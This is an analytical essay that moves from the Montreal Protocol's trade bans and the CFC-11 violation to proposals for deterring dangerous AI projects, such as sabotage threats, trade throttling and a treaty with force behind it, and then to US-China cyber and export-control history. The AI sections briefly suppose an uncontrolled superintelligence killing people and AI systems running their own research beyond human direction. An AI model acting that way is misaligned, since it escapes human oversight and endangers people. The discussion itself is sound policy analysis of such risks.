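The original trade rules, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, gave members one year from that date to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members, and three years to list products that contained them, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. Members would then ban imports of those products from non-members too. They also had to consider banning products made with CFCs but not containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) reports that experts found this last ban impracticable and that members never adopted it.

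A non-member could keep trading if it met the treaty's limits and reported its data, so countries outside the treaty knew they could avoid the trade bans by complying. The chemical weapons ban later placed similar restrictions on trade with non-members.

In London in 1990, members agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and two years later industrial countries moved their own deadline to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010. The London meeting also created a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover poorer members' compliance costs. It began with $160 million for three years, and donors promised $80 million more if China and India joined.

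### A tipping point

Scott Barrett, an economist who has studied such treaties since the 1990s, argues that the trade ban turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) set out a simple version of his model, which the following example illustrates with invented numbers.

Suppose there are eleven identical countries. Giving up CFCs costs a country 6 and brings every country, including itself, a benefit of 2. A country that acts alone therefore loses 4. If all eleven act, each gains 22 and pays 6, which leaves it 16 better off. But a country would be 20 better off if only the other ten acted, so without a trade ban the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma.

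Now suppose members stop trading with non-members, and each lost trading partner costs a country 1. A country that joins pays the net cost of 4 and loses its trade with every non-member. A country that stays out loses its trade with every member. The table leaves out the benefit of other countries' cuts, because a country gets it whether or not it joins.

| Other countries that have joined | Result of joining | Result of staying out |
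|---|---|---|
| 0 | −14 | 0 |
| 3 | −11 | −3 |
| 7 | −7 | −7 |
| 8 | −6 | −8 |
| 10 | −4 | −10 |

A country does better inside the treaty if more than seven others are members, and better outside if fewer than seven are. Full membership is stable, since leaving would lower a country's payoff from −4 to −10. Having no members is also stable, because no country wants to join first.

The minimum for entry into force helps with that. If the treaty takes effect only once nine countries have ratified it, none of them gives up CFCs or trade before then. Once it takes effect, each of the nine has eight partners and wants to stay, and the last two want to join. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, interpret the Montreal threshold this way. Even without calculating a tipping point, the negotiators could see that it made sense to wait for the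 big consumers.

Barrett and Dannenberg also tested the idea in the laboratory by having groups vote on whether to tie trade to a shared benefit. When one vote was enough to create the link, groups tried it more often but often failed to coordinate. Groups tried it less often when it required enough votes to pass the tipping point, but they succeeded more often and did better overall.

The mechanism works only if losing trade hurts enough. If a country loses 0.3 instead of 1 for each lost partner, the last country outside loses 3 by staying out and 4 by joining, so it stays out. The countries are then back in a prisoner's dilemma, however many have joined.

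### Why members would carry out the ban

In the example, a member loses 1 for each outsider it stops trading with, so an outsider might doubt that members would stop. But members could lose more by continuing to trade. A factory outside the treaty could keep using cheap CFCs, undersell factories inside it and take their customers. Production would move abroad, and so would the emissions, which damage the ozone layer wherever they come from. If a member loses 2 in this way for each outsider it keeps trading with, it is better off by 1 if it cuts the outsider off.

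Barrett calls this movement of production "leakage" and argues that the threat to ban trade was credible because a ban could prevent it. Carrying out most threats in the other cases, such as nuclear retaliation, would have hurt the side that made them. Under the ozone treaty, companies that had already switched to costlier chemicals would probably demand the ban.

The ban on importing CFCs from non-members applied from January 1990, when China, India and South Korea were all still outside the treaty, so Barrett's claim that members never had to impose the restrictions is slightly too strong. But all three countries joined in 1991 or 1992, before the ban on listed products took effect. No government has challenged the bans at GATT or the WTO.

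### Would countries have joined anyway?

The strongest rival explanation is that protecting the ozone layer was worthwhile even without trade bans. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion. These totals cover many decades and depend on how the agency valued a life, but the benefits would exceed the costs even if the agency had overestimated the benefits by a factor of fifty. Cutting CFCs was therefore not a prisoner's dilemma for the United States. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action*, which follows the legal scholar Cass Sunstein here, adds that most countries expected to gain more than they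 paid.

This explains why the United States led, but it explains less well why every country joined. A country with few cases of skin cancer and growing demand for refrigerators had less to gain, and it could get most of the benefit while other countries made the cuts.

Cheap substitutes also made the treaty easier to keep, but in 1987 many uses of CFCs had no proven replacement, so protecting the ozone layer looked harder then than it does now. The treaty was part of the reason companies developed substitutes, since it meant that the market for CFCs would close and a market for replacements would open. Barrett points out that the companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make their replacements.

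That has led some people to credit DuPont, an American company that was the largest producer of CFCs and made about a quarter of the world's supply. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, and it could hope to replace them with something more profitable. Some European officials suspected that American companies had substitutes ready. But DuPont had fought regulation for years, and it did not promise to stop making CFCs until March 1988, six months after governments signed the protocol. Its interests probably explain why the American industry did not try harder to block the treaty, but they don't explain why countries without a chemical industry joined.

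There is a better case that payments persuaded China and India to join. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that India planned to expand its production and use of CFCs and resisted joining at first. The trade ban had been in the treaty since 1987, but China and India joined only after members agreed to the fund. With their large home markets, they had less to fear from losing exports than South Korea did.

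Payments and trade bans also reinforce each other. In the numerical example, a payment of 3 from the fund cuts a country's net cost from 4 to 1, so joining becomes worthwhile once six others have joined instead of eight. Paying poorer countries made the ban easier to defend as fair, and Barrett warns that a threat that looks unfair may start a trade war.

There is some direct evidence that the trade ban led countries to join. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, the economist Wagner found in 2015 that early adoption by some countries caused others to adopt the treaty because of the trade restriction. Such an effect is always hard to separate from the effects of news and diplomacy that reached every government at once. Most likely, the high benefit brought in the rich countries, while the ban and the fund together brought in most of the rest.

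### Why Kyoto had no such threat

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrial countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 5 percent on average over 2008–12. It did not restrict trade with countries that did not join, and the United States never ratified it. Canada ratified it, but by 2005 its emissions were about 30 percent above its target, and it later withdrew.

Kyoto also relied on violators to punish themselves. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But its limit for that period required its own consent, so it could ask for one high enough to cancel the penalty. It could also just miss the target again.

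Adding a trade ban would have been hard. Customs officers can check whether a refrigerator contains CFCs, but almost everything takes energy to make, and two identical steel bars may have caused very different emissions. The ozone treaty's members had dropped this kind of ban, based on how goods are made, as impractical. A ban on all trade would have been simple to apply, but it would have hurt members so much that outsiders might not have believed they would impose it. Cutting carbon emissions also cost far more than replacing CFCs, so the penalty would have had to be larger.

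CFCs are also greenhouse gases. A study that Barrett cites calculated that by 2007 the Montreal Protocol had already cut greenhouse gas emissions by four times as much as Kyoto aimed to.

### The missing CFC-11

Once every country is a member, a ban on trade with outsiders applies to nobody, and members need some other reason to comply. Members can still restrict trade with a member that breaks the rules. Russia said in 1995 that it would miss its deadline, and the other members limited its exports of CFCs while donors paid to close its factories. Russia stopped producing CFCs at the end of 2000.

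A more serious test came from a violation that no government had reported. By 2010 all members said they had stopped making CFC-11, a gas used mainly in insulating foam. Old foam and cooling equipment would keep leaking it for decades, but its concentration in the air should have fallen faster and faster. By 2013 the concentration was falling more slowly. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the American government's ocean and atmosphere agency, announced that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

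Scientists measure CFC-11 at thirteen remote sites around the world. They know roughly how fast the atmosphere destroys it, so they can estimate how much new gas is entering. To find the source of an increase in emissions, they used stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which often recorded plumes of polluted air. As Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* explains, they combined these readings with weather data in computer models to reconstruct where each plume came from. Much of the increase came from the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

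NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) gives these estimates of annual emissions.

| Period | World (tonnes) | Eastern China (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–12 | 56,000 | 7,200 |
| 2014–17 | 70,000 | 15,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 | 5,000 |

The global figures could be wrong by about 10,000 tonnes either way. NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* attributes at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase to eastern China. Nobody has located the rest, because large parts of the world have no monitoring station downwind.

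Investigators from an environmental group and the New York Times reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11, and the Chinese authorities closed some illegal plants, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* credits the studies and investigations with prompting the crackdown. They probably did prompt it, but emissions of related chemicals suggest that production in eastern China was already falling during 2017 and 2018, so some of the decline may have begun before the announcement.

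Detection took about five years. Such a delay would be alarming in a missile treaty, but it mattered less here because nobody could gain a decisive advantage by making foam with an illegal gas. NOAA expects the episode to add less than 2.5 percent to the chlorine from long-lived gases in the atmosphere, provided the reductions last. But the foam made with the gas will leak for years, and emissions in 2019 may still have been 2,000 to 24,000 tonnes higher than they would have been without the illegal production.

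The Chinese government had little to gain from the violation, and the profits seem to have gone to private companies evading its rules. This fits Chayes and Chayes's view that states often fail to comply because they lack the capacity. Air monitoring also avoids the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, because a station in Japan can detect a banned gas without showing anyone the inside of a Chinese factory.

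### Recovery, and fewer stations

The protocol was the first United Nations treaty that every country ratified. In November 2026 the Ozone Secretariat reported that 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances had been phased out. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world, by 2045 over the Arctic, and by 2066 over Antarctica.

Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study that found a gap in the treaty, which exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products. Negotiators allowed this because they expected little to escape and thought this use would decline. The use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 percent of the chemicals leaks out, compared with the 0.5 percent negotiators assumed. At current rates, these leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about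 seven years.

Members still pay for the fund. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, they agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $360 million in new money. They made less progress on monitoring. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reported a World Meteorological Organization warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing. The members discussed building stations in regions that have few, but could not agree on terms for the host countries.

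## Proposals to deter dangerous AI projects until an agreement is ready

The slow detection of illegal CFC-11 did limited harm, but supporters of AI deterrence fear that a state that cheated on limits to advanced AI for even a few months might gain a permanent advantage. To prevent this, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage rivals' dangerous AI projects. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies.

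### Why a rival's success would be a threat

Superintelligence would be AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival state close to building it would threaten other states' survival, whether or not the rival could control the system. An uncontrolled system might kill people everywhere, while a controlled one could let the rival invent weapons faster than anyone else could respond.

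Some of those weapons, such as a cyberweapon that could wreck a country's power and water supplies, would leave nuclear deterrence in place. The greater worry is a "strategic monopoly", in which one state could disregard even the others' nuclear forces, perhaps because it could find every submarine or shoot down almost every missile. The ABM Treaty addressed a smaller version of this fear. A promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure other states, since they could not enforce it afterwards.

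The activity they most want to deter is an "intelligence recursion", their term for fully autonomous AI research and development. AI systems would design their own successors, whereas people still direct AI-assisted research. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. If a rival took three months to notice, the project would already have made two and a half years' worth of ordinary progress.

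They also expect competing governments to take too many risks. Before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at about three in a million. In a close race for superintelligence, officials might accept a chance of disaster above 10 percent if they thought losing the race would be just as bad. Other countries would share that risk without any say in it, so even an ally would have grounds to object.

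### From spying to open attack

The paper sets out a series of escalating responses. States would begin by spying on a rival's AI projects, then secretly sabotage any that looked dangerous. If that failed, they could move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then to physical attacks, and finally to wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

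Threatening to wreck a rival's bid for dominance before it succeeds is mostly what Glenn Snyder called deterrence by denial, because the threat makes the bid pointless. It becomes compellence once the project is under way.

Hendrycks and colleagues say MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because AI projects are easy to sabotage and hard to protect. No state can currently shield a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. A buried one could take three to five times as long to build and push the cost of a project to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

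States would deliberately keep data centres vulnerable, through understandings modelled on the ABM Treaty. They would also explain their escalation ladders to one another, so that nobody mistook a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They would build large data centres far from cities and stop smugglers from supplying AI chips to less predictable regimes. Inspections would help them tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary consumer services. AI systems might eventually do the inspecting and report only whether a site complied. This idea is speculative, according to the paper, but it addresses the problem Coe and Vaynman identified, that human inspectors see too much.

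### The steps from threats to an agreement

Hendrycks and colleagues write that the MAIM standoff "is not meant to persist for decades". In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say MAIM should hold off superintelligence "for some years" and call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation". They argue that states will not hurry to set up verification without a strong motive, and that the risk of sabotage would give them one. Each step of this pathway depends on further conditions.

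| Step | What else has to be true |
|---|---|
| States threaten to sabotage a recursion | They can detect it and disable it in time, and the target knows this |
| States open data centres to inspection so that rivals don't attack by mistake | Openness makes an attack less likely, and inspectors don't learn how to attack the site or copy its work |
| Inspection leads to agreed limits | The parties accept the same limits, and none expects better terms by waiting |
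| The limits hold | The others can discover and stop a violation before it succeeds |
| Relations improve, and states jointly supervise a slow recursion | They can keep any one state from seizing the result, and somebody knows how to control it |

Iran shut inspectors out after the 2025 strikes, which makes the second step doubtful. A company may be more willing to let inspectors into its data centre, since it wants to keep earning money there and has little to hide if the site only serves customers. But a government might worry that a list of sites for inspectors would also serve as a list of targets.

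At the third step, Fearon's model predicts that states will delay agreement if the standoff is tolerable. An agreement between the United States and China would also leave out other states that could attack AI projects. Under MAIM, any capable rival may disable a project it considers too dangerous, and Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, with its weak AI industry, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals' work. Israel, which could attack Iran's nuclear program, was similarly left out of the 2015 Iran deal.

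Deterrence would continue even if every step succeeded. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the goal as "a more verifiably stable deterrence regime", in which verification supplements spying and sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention joint off-switches, which would let several states shut down a project together. This deterrence is interim only in the weaker sense that an agreement would come to provide most of the restraint the threat had provided. Keeping the threat avoids the danger that restraint collapses when it ends, but each state would have to leave its most valuable data centres open to attack indefinitely.

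In the last step, which the paper's conclusion describes in one sentence, a recursion would proceed slowly under several countries' supervision, with little tolerance for risk and a negotiated division of the benefits. The conclusion does not say who would run the project or how the other countries could stop its host from taking it over, which would be a breakout by a member of the agreement.

### Could anyone see it coming?

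Jason Ross Arnold thinks MAIM's main weakness is that the United States and China cannot observe each other's progress well enough. He described the problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it was racing ahead. They might also miss a new design that needed few chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had cost much less to develop than competing American models.

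Arnold adds that the work is spread across many laboratories, that it may advance in sudden jumps, and that both governments might put out false information. Spying is also hard to keep within limits, because an agent who can tell how advanced a model is may be able to steal it.

False alarms would be common even with good intelligence if dangerous projects are rare. Suppose analysts assess 100 large projects, two of which are attempts at a recursion. They recognise a real attempt 90 percent of the time and wrongly suspect an innocent project 10 percent of the time. On average, they will raise about twelve alarms, ten of them false. If inspections cut the rate of wrongful suspicion to 1 percent, they will raise about three alarms, one of them false.

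Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals would improve visibility. Inspections would help, but by their own account the threats come first and the inspections later, so states would rely most heavily on sabotage while they had the least information about rival projects. Arnold thinks more indicators and clearer thresholds could repair the plan, and he regards MAIM as a necessary starting point.

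Hendrycks and Khoja report an argument by David Abecassis, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI. He argues that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond after a red line is crossed. They reply that most projections put the process at months or years. If a state needs two months to discover a recursion and one more to disrupt it, it has nine months to spare if the process takes a year, but is too late if it takes six weeks.

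If a red line at recursion proved too late, states could choose an earlier one. That would give more warning, but it would also forbid more of the research that states find useful, giving them more to gain by cheating.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. They point out that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and that nobody seems to want to test that threshold. But such an attack is easier to recognize than a breach of the red line they propose for AI, because everyone would notice if the power grid failed. A laboratory might hand over its research to AI gradually, and its own managers might disagree about when people had stopped directing it.

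### Sabotage is not retaliation

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two AI policy analysts, doubt that MAIM would work as nuclear deterrence has. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the two analysts argue that retaliation would be less certain and that it may be hard to tell who carried out an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because states would disrupt a project for being dangerous rather than in response to an attack. They add that a government that expects its project to fail has reason not to start it, whoever causes the failure.

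The reply is sound about denial, but Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to use early sabotage to warn a rival that others are alarmed and may go further. For that, the rival has to know that it was sabotaged and what prompted the sabotage. The 2025 paper recommends covert methods partly because they can pass for ordinary technical trouble, but a rival that sees only a technical fault may just fix it and continue. To send a warning, a state has to give up some of that secrecy, and with it some protection against escalation.

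In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the American research organisation RAND, argues that MAIM inverts the logic of nuclear deterrence. Under nuclear deterrence, neither superpower could escape retaliation by attacking first, whereas MAIM depends on first strikes that work. Arnold fears that each side might attack because it expected the other to.

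However, an attack on a data centre would leave the victim's missiles and most of its hackers unharmed, so the victim could sabotage the attacker's project in return. The threat of retaliation should weaken the temptation to strike first, but it would not deter an attacker that was about to complete superintelligence and expected to be safe from any response.

Wildeford and Delaney also question whether either country could gain a decisive lead, since American and Chinese AI seem to be only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into one the other country can't close. Neither side can settle this from past progress, because they disagree about what happens when the rate of progress changes.

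### Why stop, if stopping costs as much as sabotage?

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, argued that even a believable threat might not deter a determined state. A government would lose its project whether it stopped voluntarily or was sabotaged, so it may as well try to finish it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that success is worth 100 to a state, a sabotaged attempt is worth −5, and stopping is worth 0. The state will then proceed whenever it sees more than about a 5 percent chance of escaping sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threats should target only especially risky methods, above all a recursion. If a state can gain 20 from ordinary AI without a recursion, it will attempt one only if it sees more than about a 24 percent chance of escaping sabotage. This answers the objection well, provided that rivals can tell the two kinds of work apart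 and leave the ordinary kind alone.

They add that a determined state would have to spend heavily on protection, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Slowing such a state down would usefully give the others more time, but it would not bring an agreement closer.

The RAND team also doubts that either country could carry out the threat. Mazarr writes that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that far fewer targets would be enough, because the most advanced AI depends on a few very large data centres and a fragile chip supply. RAND's figure of hundreds of targets would become more realistic if companies learned to train advanced models across many smaller sites.

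Hendrycks and Khoja respond to the objection that sabotage is "unilateral and coercive" by arguing that a bid for total dominance is too, and they regard sabotage as self-defence. They expect international opinion to accept this view as governments grasp the danger. Until then, a government might have to attack a civilian company for research that most of the world still considers legal.

Several of these disputes stem from a disagreement about whether states would attack AI projects even if MAIM were not policy. Hendrycks and Khoja think they would, and that MAIM only makes an existing danger more orderly. Mazarr sees little sign that American or Chinese officials are thinking this way. If he is right, adopting MAIM as policy could create some of the fear it is supposed to manage.

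### What other proposals would put in its place

| Proposal | Threat in the meantime | Who makes it | What would end it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Sabotage of a bid for dominance | Any capable state | Mutual inspection and better relations, though the ability to sabotage remains | Agreed limits, then a jointly supervised project |
| Throttling | Slowing down Chinese AI | The United States | China's agreement to slow down | A mutual slowdown |
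| Restraint and resilience | Retaliation for an attack, but no first strike | Both countries | Nothing, since it is meant to last | Growing confidence that neither can overpower the other |
| Treaty against superintelligence | Penalties, and in the last resort force, against a dangerous project | The treaty's members | Confidence that development can continue safely | Renewed development |
| No arms control | Superior American power | The United States | Rivals' acceptance of American dominance | An American monopoly |

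### Threatening to slow China down

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib would use economic pressure instead of sabotage. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) called for international collaboration without threatening such pressure. In October 2026, after the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower AI development, *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposed "trade throttling for pacing". Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese AI and to give up the threat in return for a slowdown on both sides.

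This is compellence, and it follows the same outline as NATO's dual-track decision of 1979. Unlike sabotage, a trade restriction is reversible, so the United States can offer to lift it, as it did with the sanctions on Iran.

How effective the threat is depends partly on how much Chinese companies need American technology. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind the United States, and would be thirteen or fourteen months behind if it could not follow American companies so closely. Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones (a technique called distillation) and copy methods that others have already shown to work. The United States could not stop all of this, since researchers also publish their ideas and spies steal them. Ending such copying would therefore probably extend the American lead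 by about seven months at most, although tighter limits on chips could extend it further.

By the same estimate, the United States may not need a deal to begin slowing down. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would have older models to learn from and might lose about six months too. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate on its own with less risk to its lead than many people think. The argument is weaker for a long slowdown, because Chinese companies would have time to become less dependent on American models.

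China can also retaliate by restricting the rare earths it supplies for American weapons and the components it supplies for American data centres. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes Washington as wary of provoking such restrictions. The pressure may also weaken over time, because China is spending heavily to make its own chips. Selling chips to China as part of a deal is also risky, because the United States could not take them back if China later left the deal.

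A Chinese negotiator would also want to know whether the United States would ever give up the pressure. It already restricts chip exports, and in November 2026 it issued a rule aimed at overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes Washington's choice as bargaining over such controls or enforcing them firmly, with something in between the most likely result. Officials who want the controls to keep the United States ahead will not want to trade them for an agreement.

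Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down. NATO's missiles had gained advocates in much the same way.

The deal is also still vague. Pacing means choosing how fast AI development proceeds, but Leicht (2026) says in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows how to do it. It is hard to promise relief in exchange for a step that neither government has defined. China's position is a smaller obstacle than official statements suggest. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) find in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that Chinese technology and policy circles are sceptical of a slowdown but do not reject it.

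### Promising not to attack

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other's progress closely and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Most importantly, each would make its society harder to harm, with better cyber defences, protected infrastructure, and dispersed, hidden or fortified AI facilities. An attacker would then expect retaliation even if its first strike did damage.

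Under MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to stay vulnerable, because a protected project could pursue dominance without fear of attack, whereas Mazarr wants to protect them, because a country that can survive an attack has less reason to panic. They disagree because they have different expectations about how fast superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps, uneven progress across fields, and long delays while people test discoveries and build factories, so he thinks no single step would let one country overpower the other. If he is wrong, fortifying data centres would protect whichever country was about to do so.

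Mazarr accepts that leaders who expected a sudden, decisive advance might be tempted to undermine a rival's AI, but he thinks the promises and protections in his plan would soften some of the shock. These measures would do little to stop another country from losing control of its own AI, though stronger societies might survive the smaller accidents he expects.

The United States would also have to make its promise believable. Preparations for cyberattacks are secret, so China could not check that American agencies had stopped making them. A limit on America's own AI work would be easier to verify, because inspectors could visit the data centres. Congress could write either promise into law, which would bind a president more firmly than a political commitment such as the 2015 Iran deal. A later Congress could still repeal the law. The promise would be most credible if the United States would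 lose something it valued by breaking it, such as access to Chinese components.

### A treaty with force behind it

In November 2025, MIRI published a draft treaty that Abecassis co-wrote. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence until developers could build it safely. Members would ban training any model using more than 10^24 computing operations, a limit the largest models had already passed by 2023, and monitor training above 10^22. Any cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, advanced AI chips from 2022, would have to be in a facility that inspectors could monitor. The treaty would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made violations harder to detect.

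These limits are deep by the standard of Downs and colleagues, since companies would have to give up work they are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on. The draft therefore provides for strong enforcement. Members would keep AI chips from countries that refused to join. They could also take "protective actions", including military force, against any project that threatened to produce superintelligence, whether in a member country or elsewhere.

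This plan also keeps the threat of sabotage, but whereas MAIM's supporters expect threats to push states to negotiate, MIRI would have governments agree on the rules first and authorise force afterwards. Agreed rules would make an attack easier to justify and less likely to surprise its target. But the draft gives the two leading powers no reason to sign, and MIRI acknowledges that the political will does not yet exist. Force would also be much less credible against the United States or China than against a small country, a problem the ban on chemical weapons has had with Russia.

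Hendrycks and colleagues are sceptical of a voluntary halt for related reasons. Armed forces want some of the capabilities a halt would forbid, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. A treaty with inspectors and penalties would address part of this objection if the inspections work.

### The case against any agreement

Opponents of AI arms control share these doubts and conclude that the United States should stay ahead. Software is easy to copy and hide, and the same chips can be used to train a weapon or a medical tool. A government that obeyed a limit would lose its lead to one that cheated, and might discover the cheating too late. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a government can cheat undetected even when nearly every country has signed a ban.

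The case against a treaty is much weaker if the treaty provides for inspectors. Arnold points out that Chinese spies can probably see into American laboratories more easily than American spies can see into Chinese ones. If so, the United States would gain more than China from letting inspectors into both.

Trying to stay ahead could provoke rivals if superintelligence is as powerful as both camps tend to assume. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for advanced AI. Hendrycks and colleagues object that satellites could easily spot such a project, and that China would not simply wait for it to succeed. An American government that rejected every agreement might still need deterrence to protect its own data centres.

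## The United States and China: from the 2015 cyber accord to the 2026 AI talks

Most proposals for AI deterrence concern the United States and China. They have moved from threats to an agreement once before, over hacking. In September 2015, after American indictments and a threat of sanctions, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for its own firms. Both countries have since found stronger ways to hurt each other, mainly by restricting exports of chips and minerals. They have also talked about AI on and off since 2024.

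### A promise about trade secrets

In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies that made steel, aluminium, solar panels and nuclear reactors. China denied the charges and suspended a joint working group on cyber security. The officers were unlikely to stand trial, but the indictment showed that American investigators could trace an intrusion to named people in a particular unit.

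In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let the Treasury freeze the assets of foreign hackers and of companies that knowingly used what they stole. The Washington Post reported at the end of August that officials were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies. Xi was due in Washington a few weeks later, and he sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, ahead to negotiate.

The accord of 25 September ruled out hacking for commercial advantage but did not cover ordinary espionage. It would not have forbidden the recent theft of about 22 million people's records from the US government's personnel office, which American officials linked to China. The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime, set up a hotline for problems with those requests, and hold regular ministerial talks.

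Neither side had to admit wrongdoing to agree to the 2015 cyber accord. American officials had always said that the United States spied for national security and not for companies, while Chinese officials said that China did not steal trade secrets at all. But if the American accusations of theft were true, only China had to change what it was doing.

### Did the accord reduce hacking?

The best-known measurement is in *Red Line Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. FireEye examined 262 intrusions by 72 groups that it believed were working from China or for the Chinese state. The number of active intrusions fell from more than 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016.

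The decline in intrusions that FireEye recorded began in mid-2014, more than a year before the accord, so the accord cannot have started it. FireEye could count only the intrusions it found, so its count would also have fallen if hackers had become more careful. FireEye thought the groups still active had become more selective. CrowdStrike, a rival company, reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies within three weeks of the accord, starting the day after it.

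The timing of the decline in hacking fits the May 2014 indictment, but it fits Xi's military reforms about as well. He was cracking down on corruption, which would have discouraged officers from hacking for private clients, and at the end of 2015 he gathered many of the army's cyber units into a new force. FireEye thought both these reforms and American pressure contributed. The threat of sanctions is probably a better explanation for Xi's promise than for the decline in hacking.

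American officials later concluded that China had broken the 2015 agreement. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative reported that Chinese hacking for commercial gain had continued. In November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China was well outside the agreement. In December US prosecutors charged two men with working for China's civilian intelligence service in a hacking campaign against more than 45 technology companies and government agencies. China denied the allegations. If the army had handed such work over to the intelligence service, part of the earlier decline in hacking may have been only a pause during the handover.

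By 2018 the United States had also put tariffs on Chinese goods, partly over stolen technology. A government already under penalty has less to lose by cheating, but the tariffs can't be the whole explanation because the charges covered intrusions from years before. The accord was also hard to enforce, even with good evidence. A stolen aircraft engine design can help both an air force and a commercial manufacturer, so proving a theft did not prove that China had stolen for commercial advantage.

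### Chips and minerals

The United States can now threaten China with more than sanctions on a few hackers. Since October 2022 it has blocked sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment used to make them. The controls also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The best chip that Chinese companies can buy with a licence is Nvidia's H200, which is no longer Nvidia's most advanced.

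China's leverage comes from minerals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. It produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, about 80 percent of its natural graphite and 36 percent of its mined antimony, according to US government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The threat of an export ban is strongest for gallium, since buyers can get antimony from other countries.

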